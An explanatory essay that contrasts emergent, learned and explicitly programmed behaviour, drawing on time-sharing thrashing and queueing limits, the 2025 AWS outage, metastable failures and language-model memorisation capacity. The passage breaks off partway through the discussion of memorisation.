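# Emergent and explicitly programmed behaviour in software, and what the distinction means for large neural networks

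## What it means for a behaviour to be programmed, emergent or learned

Explicitly programmed behaviour is behaviour that a person specified in code, a setting or a written instruction. Emergent behaviour results from how a system's components interact, and no component specifies it. Large neural networks, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have learned behaviour, which results from numbers set by an automatic training process rather than from a rule that a person wrote. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who wants to change a behaviour first needs to know where to look for it, and sometimes no part of the system specifies it.

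Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, described such a case in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage headed "Epiphenomena". Two systems programmers had told him that the computer he was using could comfortably handle up to about 35 users at once, but that response time rose sharply at around that number. Hofstadter joked that they should find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. The number wasn't stored anywhere, because the limit resulted from how the whole system was organised, with many programs competing for the same machine. He compared it to a sprinter's time of 9.3 seconds for 100 yards, which isn't stored anywhere in the sprinter's body.

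The joke combines two questions. The first is whether a person, a training process or nothing specified the behaviour. The second is whether the behaviour is in one place in the system, spread over many places, or nowhere until the system runs. For the 35 users the answers are "nothing" and "nowhere", so they are easy to mistake for a single answer. But the two answers can vary independently. A programmer can write one rule and scatter copies of it through twenty files, and a training process can leave a behaviour in a handful of identifiable parts.

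A website might reject passwords shorter than 12 characters because a programmer chose that minimum and put it in one line of code or a settings file. If the programmer changes it to 16, the site will reject a 14-character password. A shared computer system might also slow down sharply when more than about 35 people use it at once, even though nobody wrote that limit into the code. To change the limit, an engineer has to alter something else, such as the amount of memory or the way the system shares out processor time, and then measure again to find the new limit.

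A language model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" fits neither pattern. Training on text produced the behaviour, and nobody wrote a rule about Canberra. Yet the fact is stored in the model's file of numbers even when the machine is off, and copying the file to another computer copies the fact too. The operating system's limit of 35, by contrast, would change on a faster computer. No single number in the file is labelled "Canberra", though, and researchers have to find out by experiment how widely such a fact is spread over the numbers.

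### How a language model is built, trained and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) proposed calling such a model "large" if its training text reaches about a billion tokens, regardless of the model's own size. In common use, "large" refers to the size of both the model and its training text.

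The model is a network of simple units. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and some similar adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. PaLM, which Google introduced in 2022, has 540 billion of them. Engineers arrange the units in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The fixed function matters because it makes the layers nonlinear. As Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, if every layer were linear, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer and could not represent anything complicated.

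Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose layers also contain attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head scores that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. In "Anna lent Tom her bicycle because he", a head might put most of its weight for "he" on "Tom". People wrote the instruction to score and average, but the scores depend on parameters learned in training, not on a written instruction that "he" should draw on "Tom".

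Training begins with random parameter values. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p: about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would respond to a small change in it. Each parameter w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

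new w = old w − (step size) × (rate at which the loss rises with w)

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a neural network to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. This is the only objective, and many researchers were surprised by how many abilities it produced, including grammar, writing working code and recalling facts.

Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods change the model's parameters. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before the user's text each time the model runs. It leaves the parameters unchanged, and deleting a sentence from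 it takes effect at the next run. An instruction in a system prompt is explicitly programmed in the sense that a person specified it, although the model's tendency to follow instructions is learned.

People write or choose much of a language model: the architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the scoring scheme, the system prompt, and settings such as the "temperature", which controls how often the program picks a less likely token. They do not write the parameter values and cannot predict them. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) which found that changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can have the same effect as setting all the starting weights to new random values, so two training runs with practically identical code can produce quite different parameter values.

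Copying can be built in by a network's designers or learned in training. A program that summarises news, for example, has to reproduce names it has not encountered before. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) contrasts two ways of getting there. In 2017, See and colleagues built a dedicated copying mechanism into an older type of network. The designers of the transformer included no such mechanism. They let each position draw on every earlier one, largely so that the computation would run efficiently on parallel hardware, and researchers later noticed that the trained models copied anyway. Other researchers then traced the copying to particular attention heads. Training produced this behaviour, yet it can be located in specific parts of the network, so a behaviour's origin and its location are separate questions.

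### Four uses of the word "emergent"

Holtzman and colleagues call the transformer's copying emergent, and many would agree. But writers on software and writers on machine learning use the word to mean different things, and some disagreements about language models are partly about which meaning people are using.

In software, "emergent" has mostly described unwanted behaviour. Mogul wrote in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) that complex systems often behave in unexpected ways that are hard to predict from the behaviour of their components, and he called this emergent behaviour. He wanted better tools for anticipating and diagnosing the unwanted kind. Rushby observes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that Mogul's examples come mostly from operating systems and networks, and that they concern slowdowns and unfair sharing more than outright failure. Hofstadter's example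 of the 35 users also concerns a slowdown.

Gomez (2009) objects to this definition in *11/3 Reviews*, a collection of student responses to Mogul's paper from a course at Brown University. Ants and drivers act without a view of the whole, but a software author generally has one, so a failure to foresee what the software will do looks like an ordinary bug. Rushby's doubts go further, and imply that "emergent" means little more than "not yet explained". He notes that traffic jams seem emergent until the model includes the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake, after which the jam plainly follows from the rules.

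The complaint defeats any definition of emergence that rests on surprise, but not the requirement that no component specifies the behaviour. An engineer who fully understands why the machine slows down at 35 users, and who predicted that exact number, still cannot find the number 35 in the code. The definition can therefore leave out surprise and keep the requirement about components.

Machine learning researchers often use "emergent" more narrowly. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), found this to be the most common definition in academic work. This definition compares models with one another and doesn't describe how the parts of any one model interact. Similarly, the textbook treatment *From Approximation to Emergence*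 (2026) defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified measurement, and doesn't treat the word as an explanation. (Researchers separately dispute whether the abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how they are scored.) *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) rejects this usage and reserves the term for "global order growing spontaneously from local interaction", which is much closer to what happened on Hofstadter's computer.

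"Emergent" is also used for anything a model can do without having been explicitly trained to do it. Rogers and Luccioni criticise two possible readings of this definition. The first is that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Showing this would require searching the training text for any relevant evidence, and they knew of no study that had done so and no method for doing it. The second is only that the developers did not know the evidence was there. In that case, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. They give the example of chess. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking moves, though often illegal ones, and the web is full of chess transcripts. They also found authors who use "emergent" for the opposite, a property that a model did learn from its pretraining data, and they suggest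 calling such properties "learned" instead.

### A stricter test, and the case against it

The most demanding use of "emergence" comes from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from examples like fluids. One can describe water by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but one can also predict its flow using only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. For them, emergence requires at least that a system has become organised so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. The change does not have to be sudden to meet this requirement.

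They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold. As generic parts are added, the system may take on a new organisation that permits a shorter description. It may pass through something like a phase transition, as water does when it freezes. It may form compressed internal representations and use them. It may develop a small internal "alphabet" of building blocks that combine to encode many regularities. What it acquires on one task may carry over to different ones.

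To explain a special difficulty with language models, Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergence from simple parts ("knowledge-out") from emergence out of structured input ("knowledge-in"). Quartz generates a voltage under pressure because of how large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms behave when bonded together. No designer aimed at this, and no atom was adjusted to produce it. Brains, economies and language models, by contrast, take in a great deal of structure from their surroundings, and adaptation adjusts their components one by one. Any impressive structure in their behaviour may simply be structure they took in. Such systems can still show emergence. Birds in a flock, for example, follow evolved local rules about spacing and alignment, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles in a way that a few variables describe. But when the input is structured, a claim of emergence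 has to identify both the local mechanism and the simpler global description, because behaviour seen from outside is not enough to establish it.

Hofstadter's example of a computer that slowed down at 35 users meets this standard fairly well, although Krakauer and colleagues do not discuss it. Engineers designed every part of the computer, but nobody designed or trained it to slow down at that point, just as nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage. The programmers could predict the slowdown from a single variable, the number of people logged in, well enough to plan around it.

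In their view, most claims of emergence in language models are weaker because the evidence consists of test scores. A jump in a score does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised. An ordinary program may do nothing useful until its author adds the last control loop and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence. The comparison with freezing water is also weak because temperature is one number, while the "scale" of a language model can mean a mass of human text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. If extensive training has in effect "programmed" the behaviour, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". Emergence explains less of a model's behaviour when the training text already describes more of the world.

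Krakauer and colleagues see OthelloGPT as a better candidate for emergence. Researchers trained this small transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it contained an internal representation of the board. This is at least evidence about the inside of a network. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitate to call it emergent, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. Berti and colleagues apply much the same standard. They ask whether a compact mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism makes the individual weights irrelevant. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent have never been tested in this way, so the claims about them are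 unproven, though not shown to be false.

Havlík makes the best case for a looser usage, though he was not replying to Krakauer and colleagues. We understand what a single artificial neuron does, but a network that recognises cats has an ability that no single neuron or layer has and that is spread across the weights. He argues that one cannot calculate the network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons and has to train it to find out. He borrows from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who called a system weakly emergent if its large-scale states can be derived only by simulating it step by step. On this account, emergence does not depend on a model's size or on how suddenly an ability appears. If people had only ever built very large models, they would never have seen a small model fail, and Wei's definition would not apply to any ability, yet the abilities would have arisen in the same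 way.

That thought experiment seems to me decisive against defining emergence by size, and Krakauer and colleagues would presumably welcome it.

Rogers and Luccioni disagree with Havlík about whether an ability counts as emergent just because nobody can derive it from the neurons. They accept that a notion of this kind fits language models, at least while researchers cannot use a model's weights to explain what it encodes, but add that it fits a small network for sorting film reviews into good and bad equally well. Havlík also holds that no description of individual neurons could yield the ability even in principle, which is hard to reconcile with the attention heads that researchers have already linked to copying.

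Another problem with his usage is that it puts the 35 users and the capital of Australia under one heading. No file on Hofstadter's computer contained the number 35, whereas a language model's parameters store the fact that Canberra is the capital, and copying them to another machine copies that fact too. Calling the second kind of behaviour "learned" marks this difference and leaves open whether a particular learned behaviour also meets the stricter test.

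## Computers that fail past a certain load: time-sharing in the 1960s and Amazon's cloud in 2025

A time-sharing system lets one computer serve many people at terminals by running each person's program briefly in turn. By the end of the 1960s, engineers could calculate roughly how many users such a machine could support. Two different calculations can produce the 35-user limit in Hofstadter's story, one based on a shortage of memory and the other on a queue for the processor.

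### How one extra program can stop a machine

Denning's *Thrashing* (1968) analysed how computers fail when their memory is overloaded. These computers had a small, fast main memory and a much larger, slower store on a spinning drum or disk. The operating system divided each program into blocks of equal size, called pages, and brought a page into main memory only when the program referred to it. If main memory was full, the system removed another page to make room. This arrangement, known as paging, let several programs share a memory too small to hold all of them complete.

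Paging works because, over any short stretch, a program keeps returning to a few of its pages, such as the page with a loop in it and the page with the table that the loop reads. Denning defined a program's working set as the pages it has referred to during its most recent τ steps. The designer picks the shortest τ that still captures the pages the program is currently using most. A program runs well if its whole working set is in main memory.

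Suppose main memory holds 1,050 pages and each program has a working set of 30. Then 35 programs fit. With a 36th, the working sets add up to 1,080 pages, and a program can get a page it needs only by displacing one that another program is about to need. Denning called this threshold the critical number. Here it is 1,050 divided by 30, or 35, and neither the operating system nor any of the programs contains it.

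Being 30 pages short in 1,080 sounds harmless. To show why it isn't, Denning defined an efficiency e(m), the share of its time that a program spends computing instead of waiting for pages:

e(m) = 1 / (1 + mT)

Here m is the probability that a program's next reference is to a missing page, and T is the time needed to fetch that page, measured in memory references. A program that makes V references waits for about mV pages, each taking T to fetch, so its total time is V + VmT. Dividing V by that total gives the formula. Denning assumed one reference per microsecond and estimated T at 10,000, or a hundredth of a second, for a fast drum.

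He made the next step in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers. In this example, 35 identical programs just fill the memory, each has its own processor, and m is 0.00001. Each program misses a page once in 100,000 references, so it computes for a tenth of a second and then waits for a hundredth of a second. Here mT is 0.1 and e is about 0.91, so on average about 32 of the 35 processors are busy. Now a 36th program enters and takes its space evenly from the others. Each program then lacks one thirty-sixth of the pages it is using, so Denning raises m by 1/36, to about 0.028. This raises mT to 278 and lowers e to 0.0036. Together, the 36 programs now keep only about 0.13 of one processor busy, because each computes for about 36 microseconds and then waits 10,000 microseconds for the drum.

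Most machines of the time had far fewer than 35 processors. On a machine with one, by the same arithmetic, the processor is almost always busy before the 36th program arrives and idle about 87% of the time afterwards. In this state, called thrashing, the machine seems hopelessly overloaded to the people at the terminals even though its processor is mostly idle.

The model assumes that the programs are identical and share no pages, that switching between them takes no time, and that T stays fixed. Denning warned that arguments from averages only approximate real behaviour, and that this one fails unless T is far larger than the number of programs. The most pessimistic assumption is that a program lacking one thirty-sixth of its pages will miss on one reference in 36. Real programs often refer to the same page many times before moving on. If they did so 100 times in a row, m would rise by only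 1/3,600, and about 9 processors would stay busy instead of 0.13. Even then, one extra program would have cut the machine's output by more than two thirds. Keeping T fixed is too optimistic, since 36 programs queueing for the same drum would each wait much longer than a hundredth of a second.

### The same limit from a queue

A computer with plenty of memory also has a limit, because its users have to take turns. Suppose that a user thinks and types for Z seconds and then sends a request that needs D seconds of service in total, of which Dmax seconds are at the busiest device. If nobody ever had to wait, N users would send N/(Z + D) requests per second. The busiest device can't finish more than 1/Dmax per second. The two rates are equal when

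N* = (Z + D) / Dmax

With more than N* users, somebody is certain to be waiting. If people think for 17 seconds between requests, and each request needs half a second on the processor and nothing else, N* is 17.5 divided by 0.5, which is 35.

Denning and Buzen (1978), who gave the formula for machines with several devices, credit the idea of a saturation point to Leonard Kleinrock's 1968 paper *Certain analytic results for time-shared processors*. Chanson and Sinha (1980) explain in *Optimal Load Control in Combined Batch-Interactive Computer Systems* that Kleinrock put this point where two straight lines cross on a graph of response time against the number of users. One line is flat and shows the response time for a user alone on the machine. The other is the sloping line that the curve approaches under heavy load.

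Past that point the machine gets slower at a steady rate and doesn't collapse. The textbook chapter *Bounds on Performance* shows that the average response time can't be lower than N × Dmax − Z, so in this example each extra user adds half a second. The real average is somewhat worse than this best case, since requests arrive irregularly and some queueing happens well before N*. Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, derived a formula for the average, assuming that thinking and service times vary randomly and that the users with waiting requests share the processor equally:

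average response time = N × D / (1 − p₀) − Z

where p₀ is the probability that the processor is idle, which itself depends on N, Z and D. For the example, the two calculations give these response times in seconds:

| Users | Best possible | Average by Scherr's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 35 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 45 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Scherr tested his model on the Compatible Time-Sharing System at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over 112 hours of weekday use in the winter of 1964–65, he recorded about 80,000 commands. On average, users spent 35.2 seconds thinking and typing between requests. Each request took an average of 0.88 seconds of processing, plus 0.56 seconds when the processor was idle while the system moved programs in and out of memory. The formula's predictions were close to the measured response times. With these averages, the equation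 for N* gives a limit of about 25 users.

Hofstadter doesn't report which cause applied to his machine, and either could make response time rise sharply at around 35 users. Some machines were also specified as supporting 35 users. *Measures, models and measurements for time-shared computer utilities* (Estrin and Kleinrock, 1967) describes a system at the System Development Corporation that could "handle up to 35 users" at teletypes, but doesn't explain whether that figure came from a setting, the number of connections or experience.

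### Turning 35 into 60

In the memory example, raising the limit to 60 takes 1,800 pages of main memory instead of 1,050. Programmers could get the same result with the existing memory by rewriting their programs to need 17.5 pages at a time instead of 30. In the queueing example, raising the limit to 60 means cutting the service time of a request from 0.5 seconds to about 0.29, through a faster processor or less demanding programs. The limit would also rise to 60, with no change to the machine, if users took 29.5 seconds to think instead of 17.

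Faster storage helps in both cases. In Denning's model, it leaves the critical number at 35 but reduces the loss from exceeding it. With T at 100 instead of 10,000, the 36 programs would keep between 9 and 10 processors busy. Denning cites a group at Carnegie-Mellon University that replaced a drum with slow core memory, which cut the time to fetch a page from about 10 milliseconds to about 1, and got roughly ten times as much work from the machine. Where moving programs in and out of memory takes up part of every request, faster storage also raises N*. Scherr simulated a version of the MIT system that did some of this moving while the processor worked on something else. The idle time fell from 0.56 to 0.33 seconds per request, which would raise the limit from about 25 users to about 30.

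Speeding up the wrong part of a computer system gains little and may even make performance worse. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company whose supplier had led it to expect 1.5 to 2 times the performance of its old computer from a new model. The new model had a much faster disk but a slightly slower processor, and the processor was the bottleneck. Calculations and then tests showed that it would perform worse than the old machine with about fifteen or more terminals in use. Denning and Buzen work through a case in which interactive users share a machine with long-running "batch" jobs. A processor five times as fast lets through many more batch jobs, which crowd the disk, and the interactive users' response time rises from 4 seconds to at least 7.8.

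A different approach is to keep the load below the limit. *Fundamentals of Time Shared Computers*, a 1968 article in the trade magazine *Computer Design*, distinguished two policies, "denied access" and "degraded service". Under denied access the system admits a fixed number of users, so there is a number to find and change, as Hofstadter's joke supposed. If an operator raised it from 35 to 60 on the machine in the memory example, 60 people could log in and the machine would thrash.

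Denning proposed a written rule that contains no such number. Under his working-set policy, a program may run only if main memory has room for its entire working set, and the system never takes a working-set page away from a running program. The 36th program therefore waits until another finishes. The number of programs admitted depends on the size of their working sets, so if these shrink to 20 pages, the same rule admits 52 programs. This explicitly programmed behaviour prevents an emergent failure, and nobody has to know in advance where the failure would begin.

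Even a crude rule can greatly reduce thrashing. A course chapter from the University of Auckland, also titled *Thrashing*, describes the university's first interactive computer, which thrashed whenever a few people ran a large program such as a compiler at the same time. Five identical jobs took about 62 minutes when the system let them all run freely. After staff changed the system so that only one job could use the compiler at a time, the same jobs took 11 minutes.

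A fixed threshold is a problem because the right value keeps changing. Chanson and Sinha cite the Michigan Terminal System, which regularly compared five measures of load with stored limits and treated the machine as saturated if any measure exceeded its limit. In their view, such limits are bound to be too strict for some mixtures of work and too lax for others. They proposed recalculating N* every few seconds from current measurements and starting new batch jobs only while there was room below it.

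### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers and software over the internet. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its operations in Northern Virginia had an outage of more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a programming fault that started the outage and a collapse under load that prolonged it. All times below are Pacific.

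The programming fault was in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of numerical addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly made new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied them. Before starting to apply a list, an Enactor checked once that the list was newer than the one in use.

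Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. By the time it reached the main entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, its check was out of date, because another Enactor had already applied a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The faster Enactor then finished its round and ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one that had just gone into effect. This removed every address for the service and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new list, so engineers had to step in.

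From 11:48 p.m., computers that looked up DynamoDB's address found nothing. Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25.

Programmers call a fault like this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The empty entry was emergent, because it followed from how the Enactors interacted, but the mistake that allowed it is in a specific part of the code and can be repaired there. The program checks too early and doesn't repeat the check before writing. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on.

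The collapse happened in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers that run them. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it manages the server, and has to complete a check with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual computers already running carried on, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

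When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager started to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the system queued more work to try again. The manager was working constantly but making no progress, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

AWS hasn't published figures for the lease manager, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a manager can set up 100 leases per second, divides its effort evenly among all the attempts in progress, and has a time limit of 60 seconds for each attempt. If 5,000 servers need leases at once, every attempt succeeds after 50 seconds. If 9,000 need them, every attempt would take 90 seconds, so all of them fail when they are two thirds done and start again. The manager could repeat this indefinitely without completing a lease. The most it can handle at once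 is 6,000, which is the time limit written in its code multiplied by a speed that isn't written there. If an engineer lets in only 3,000 servers at a time, each batch takes 30 seconds and all 9,000 have leases after 90 seconds.

The real recovery relied on the same principle. AWS had no established procedure for the situation, and its engineers tried several measures before one worked. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and by 5:28 every server in the region had a lease again.

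The delay had meanwhile created a backlog for another program, the Network Manager, which had to send network settings to all the new virtual computers. From 6:21 it fell behind, and new machines started without working connections. The health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, then failed on healthy equipment. The checks alternated between failure and success, so the system kept withdrawing capacity and putting it back, and the extra work slowed the checks. Engineers stopped the withdrawals at 9:36 by turning off automatic failover. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m.

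The planned repairs reflect the difference between the two failures. AWS promised to correct particular code to fix the race condition. It reported no such error in the lease manager, and announced new tests of the recovery process at scale. It also planned to improve the throttle in the systems that distribute data across EC2, so that the rate at which they accept work depends on how much is already waiting. This resembles Denning's 1968 rule, which admits new work only when there is room for it.

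### Failures that outlast their cause

Thrashing normally ends when the load goes away. If the 36th program leaves, the other 35 fit into memory again, and the machine recovers after fetching some pages. The lease manager, however, remained stuck for about three hours after DynamoDB was working again. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own activity keeps it there after the event is over. AWS doesn't use the term, but the lease manager's failure fits the description.

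The internet had failed in a similar way in October 1986. Van Jacobson reported in a 1988 paper, *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, that the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers on the network sent a packet of data again if no acknowledgement arrived in time. On a crowded network many acknowledgements came late, so the computers sent extra copies, which crowded the network further. Jacobson's remedy made senders cut their rate sharply after a loss and raise it again gradually.

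Resending is a sensible precaution when packets are really lost. Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause of such failures is often a feature like this, which makes a system more efficient or more reliable. The failures can occur without any hardware fault, configuration error or bug.

Such failures are uncommon but severe. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and counted 22 cases at 11 organisations, including four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Huang's conference slides (2022) add that the search covered more than 600 reports and that the failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. Engineers' errors triggered about 45% of them.

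*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), several of whose authors work at AWS, shows that this can happen with just one server and one client. The server can answer 10 requests per second, and the client normally sends 5. If no answer comes within 5 seconds, the client tries again, up to five times. In the simulation, the client sends 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then goes back to 5. In the half hour that follows, a server whose queue can hold 150 requests does not recover, but one whose queue can hold only 35 does.

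At 10 requests per second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up on it and sent another. Each original request can arrive six times, which turns 5 requests per second into as many as 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive within the 5-second time limit and the retries stop. The queue limit is a written setting that anyone can look up and change, but nobody wrote down that it becomes dangerous at around 50 (10 requests per second times 5 seconds).

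In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how components interact. They define a metastable fault as a loop in which each component would settle down if left alone, but disturbs the others as it does so. They simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per step while clients send 30 new requests per step and retry every four steps. The system recovers from a modest surge, but after a longer or larger one the backlog grows without end, even though clients have gone back to sending 30 new requests. The usual emergency response is to turn some users away, which reduces the load but leaves the loop in place. Farahbakhsh and colleagues removed the failure without making the server faster, by making clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Having the server handle first-time requests before retries, also at the same server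 speed, worked better because it avoided the extra delay.

### Unpredictable, or only unpredicted?

Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as black swans, events that nothing in the past points to, and as "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". The engineer Marc Brooker (2021), in a blog post on their paper, thought it overstated how new the problem was. He pointed out that people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about similar problems.

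The older cases support him. Scherr's formula predicted the response times of a real machine from only the number of users and two averages. Anyone who knew the sizes of the working sets could have calculated Denning's critical number by division. These limits do not even meet the criterion for weak emergence that Havlík takes from Bedau, since a short formula predicts them without step-by-step simulation.

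Recent work extends this kind of prediction to failures that sustain themselves. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system can fail this way. Isaacs and colleagues use a series of increasingly realistic tools. A mathematical model of the queue gives an answer in seconds, a simulation takes minutes, and an imitation of the service on real cloud hardware takes hours. The mathematical model correctly predicted that the server with the short queue would recover and that the one with the long queue probably would not.

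However, the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher on real hardware than in the simulation, and the team was still investigating why. They also conceded that these predictions are of little use to service operators until a test on the actual system confirms them.

Knowing what to model is harder. A large service has many settings and possible shocks, and testing every combination would take far too long. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the fault was so subtle that engineers would have struggled to find it without a detailed report written afterwards. They redesigned the component so that engineers wouldn't need to find such faults, and proved that it would recover from every shock of a specified kind, whatever loop the shock set off. The proof doesn't cover kinds of shock that nobody thought to specify.

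On this evidence, engineers could predict more of these failures than they do. The lease manager's failure probably depended only on the number of servers, the time each lease took and the time limit, all of which AWS could have measured. But AWS would first have had to ask what happens when nearly every lease in a region expires on the same night, and its plan for new tests of the recovery process suggests that it hadn't tested for this. Predicting how the failure would affect other services would have been harder. Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three interdependent services, whereas in October 2025 the trouble spread from DynamoDB to the lease manager, then to the Network Manager and the load balancers, and then to customers' own software.

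## How much a language model can memorise

A language model can store only so much of its training data, and nobody sets this limit either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models built like OpenAI's GPT series. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) The number 3.6 appears nowhere in the architecture or the training program, just as 35 appeared nowhere in Hofstadter's operating system. The researchers had to find it by training models on more and more data and seeing where the amount stored stopped growing.

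### Measuring storage with random strings

When a model completes a sentence correctly, it may have stored that sentence, or it may have learned enough English to predict the ending. Morris and colleagues ruled out the second possibility by training models on strings of random tokens. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model that predicts a string better than chance must have stored something about that string.

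Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the procedure with strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possible tokens. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a whole string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculate how many bits it would take to write down the string with the model's help:

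code length = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole string. The code length is the training loss summed over the string's tokens, in bits. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code length is 1 bit per token, or 64 bits for the string. The model has then stored 704 − 64 = 640 bits of the string. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored strings outside the training set, for which the number of bits stored should be zero. It was less than a quarter of a bit per string.

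The researchers add up the savings over all the training strings, then repeat this with larger sets. While the set is small, the model stores nearly all of it, so the total grows with the set. Eventually the total stops rising, and its highest value is the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that one model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings of 704 bits.

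In measurements of sixteen small models of different depths and widths, the models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the memory raised the capacity by only 9%, because the extra bits mostly record finer digits of each number. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.50001 has almost no effect on the model's probabilities, so training can't store much in those digits.

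Experiments with rounding support this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, rounded the parameters of trained models from 16 bits to 8 and found practically no loss of stored facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut their models' capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

### Gigabytes of storage, terabytes of text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is less than a quarter of the 16 gigabytes that the parameters take up at 16 bits each. This assumes that the 3.6-bit figure still applies to a model more than a thousand times larger than the one with 6.86 million parameters.

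Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which they put at 7 terabytes. That figure must be too low for uncompressed text, because it allows less than half a byte per token. At roughly four characters per token, the text would fill about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the model could memorise. Even 7 terabytes would be almost 2,000 times what it could memorise.

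One figure caption in the original paper gives the capacity of the model with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 MB, where "MB" evidently stands for megabits rather than the usual megabytes. The paper's table gives the capacity as 25.1 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes, and dividing 25.1 million by 2²⁰ (the binary "mega") gives 23.9.

### What happens when the text doesn't fit

With real text, researchers have to separate what a model has stored about a passage from what it has learned about language in general. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits it took to encode a passage using the model's predictions, and compared this with the figure for a reference model that represented general knowledge. They counted only the bits the model saved over the reference model as memorisation. Many models can predict that a sentence about the Eiffel Tower will mention Paris, for example, but a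 model can predict the phone number at the bottom of a particular web page only if it has stored it.

Researchers trained models on larger and larger samples of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorised less and became better at predicting new passages. The error on new text began to fall again at about the point where the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity, a second fall known as "double descent".

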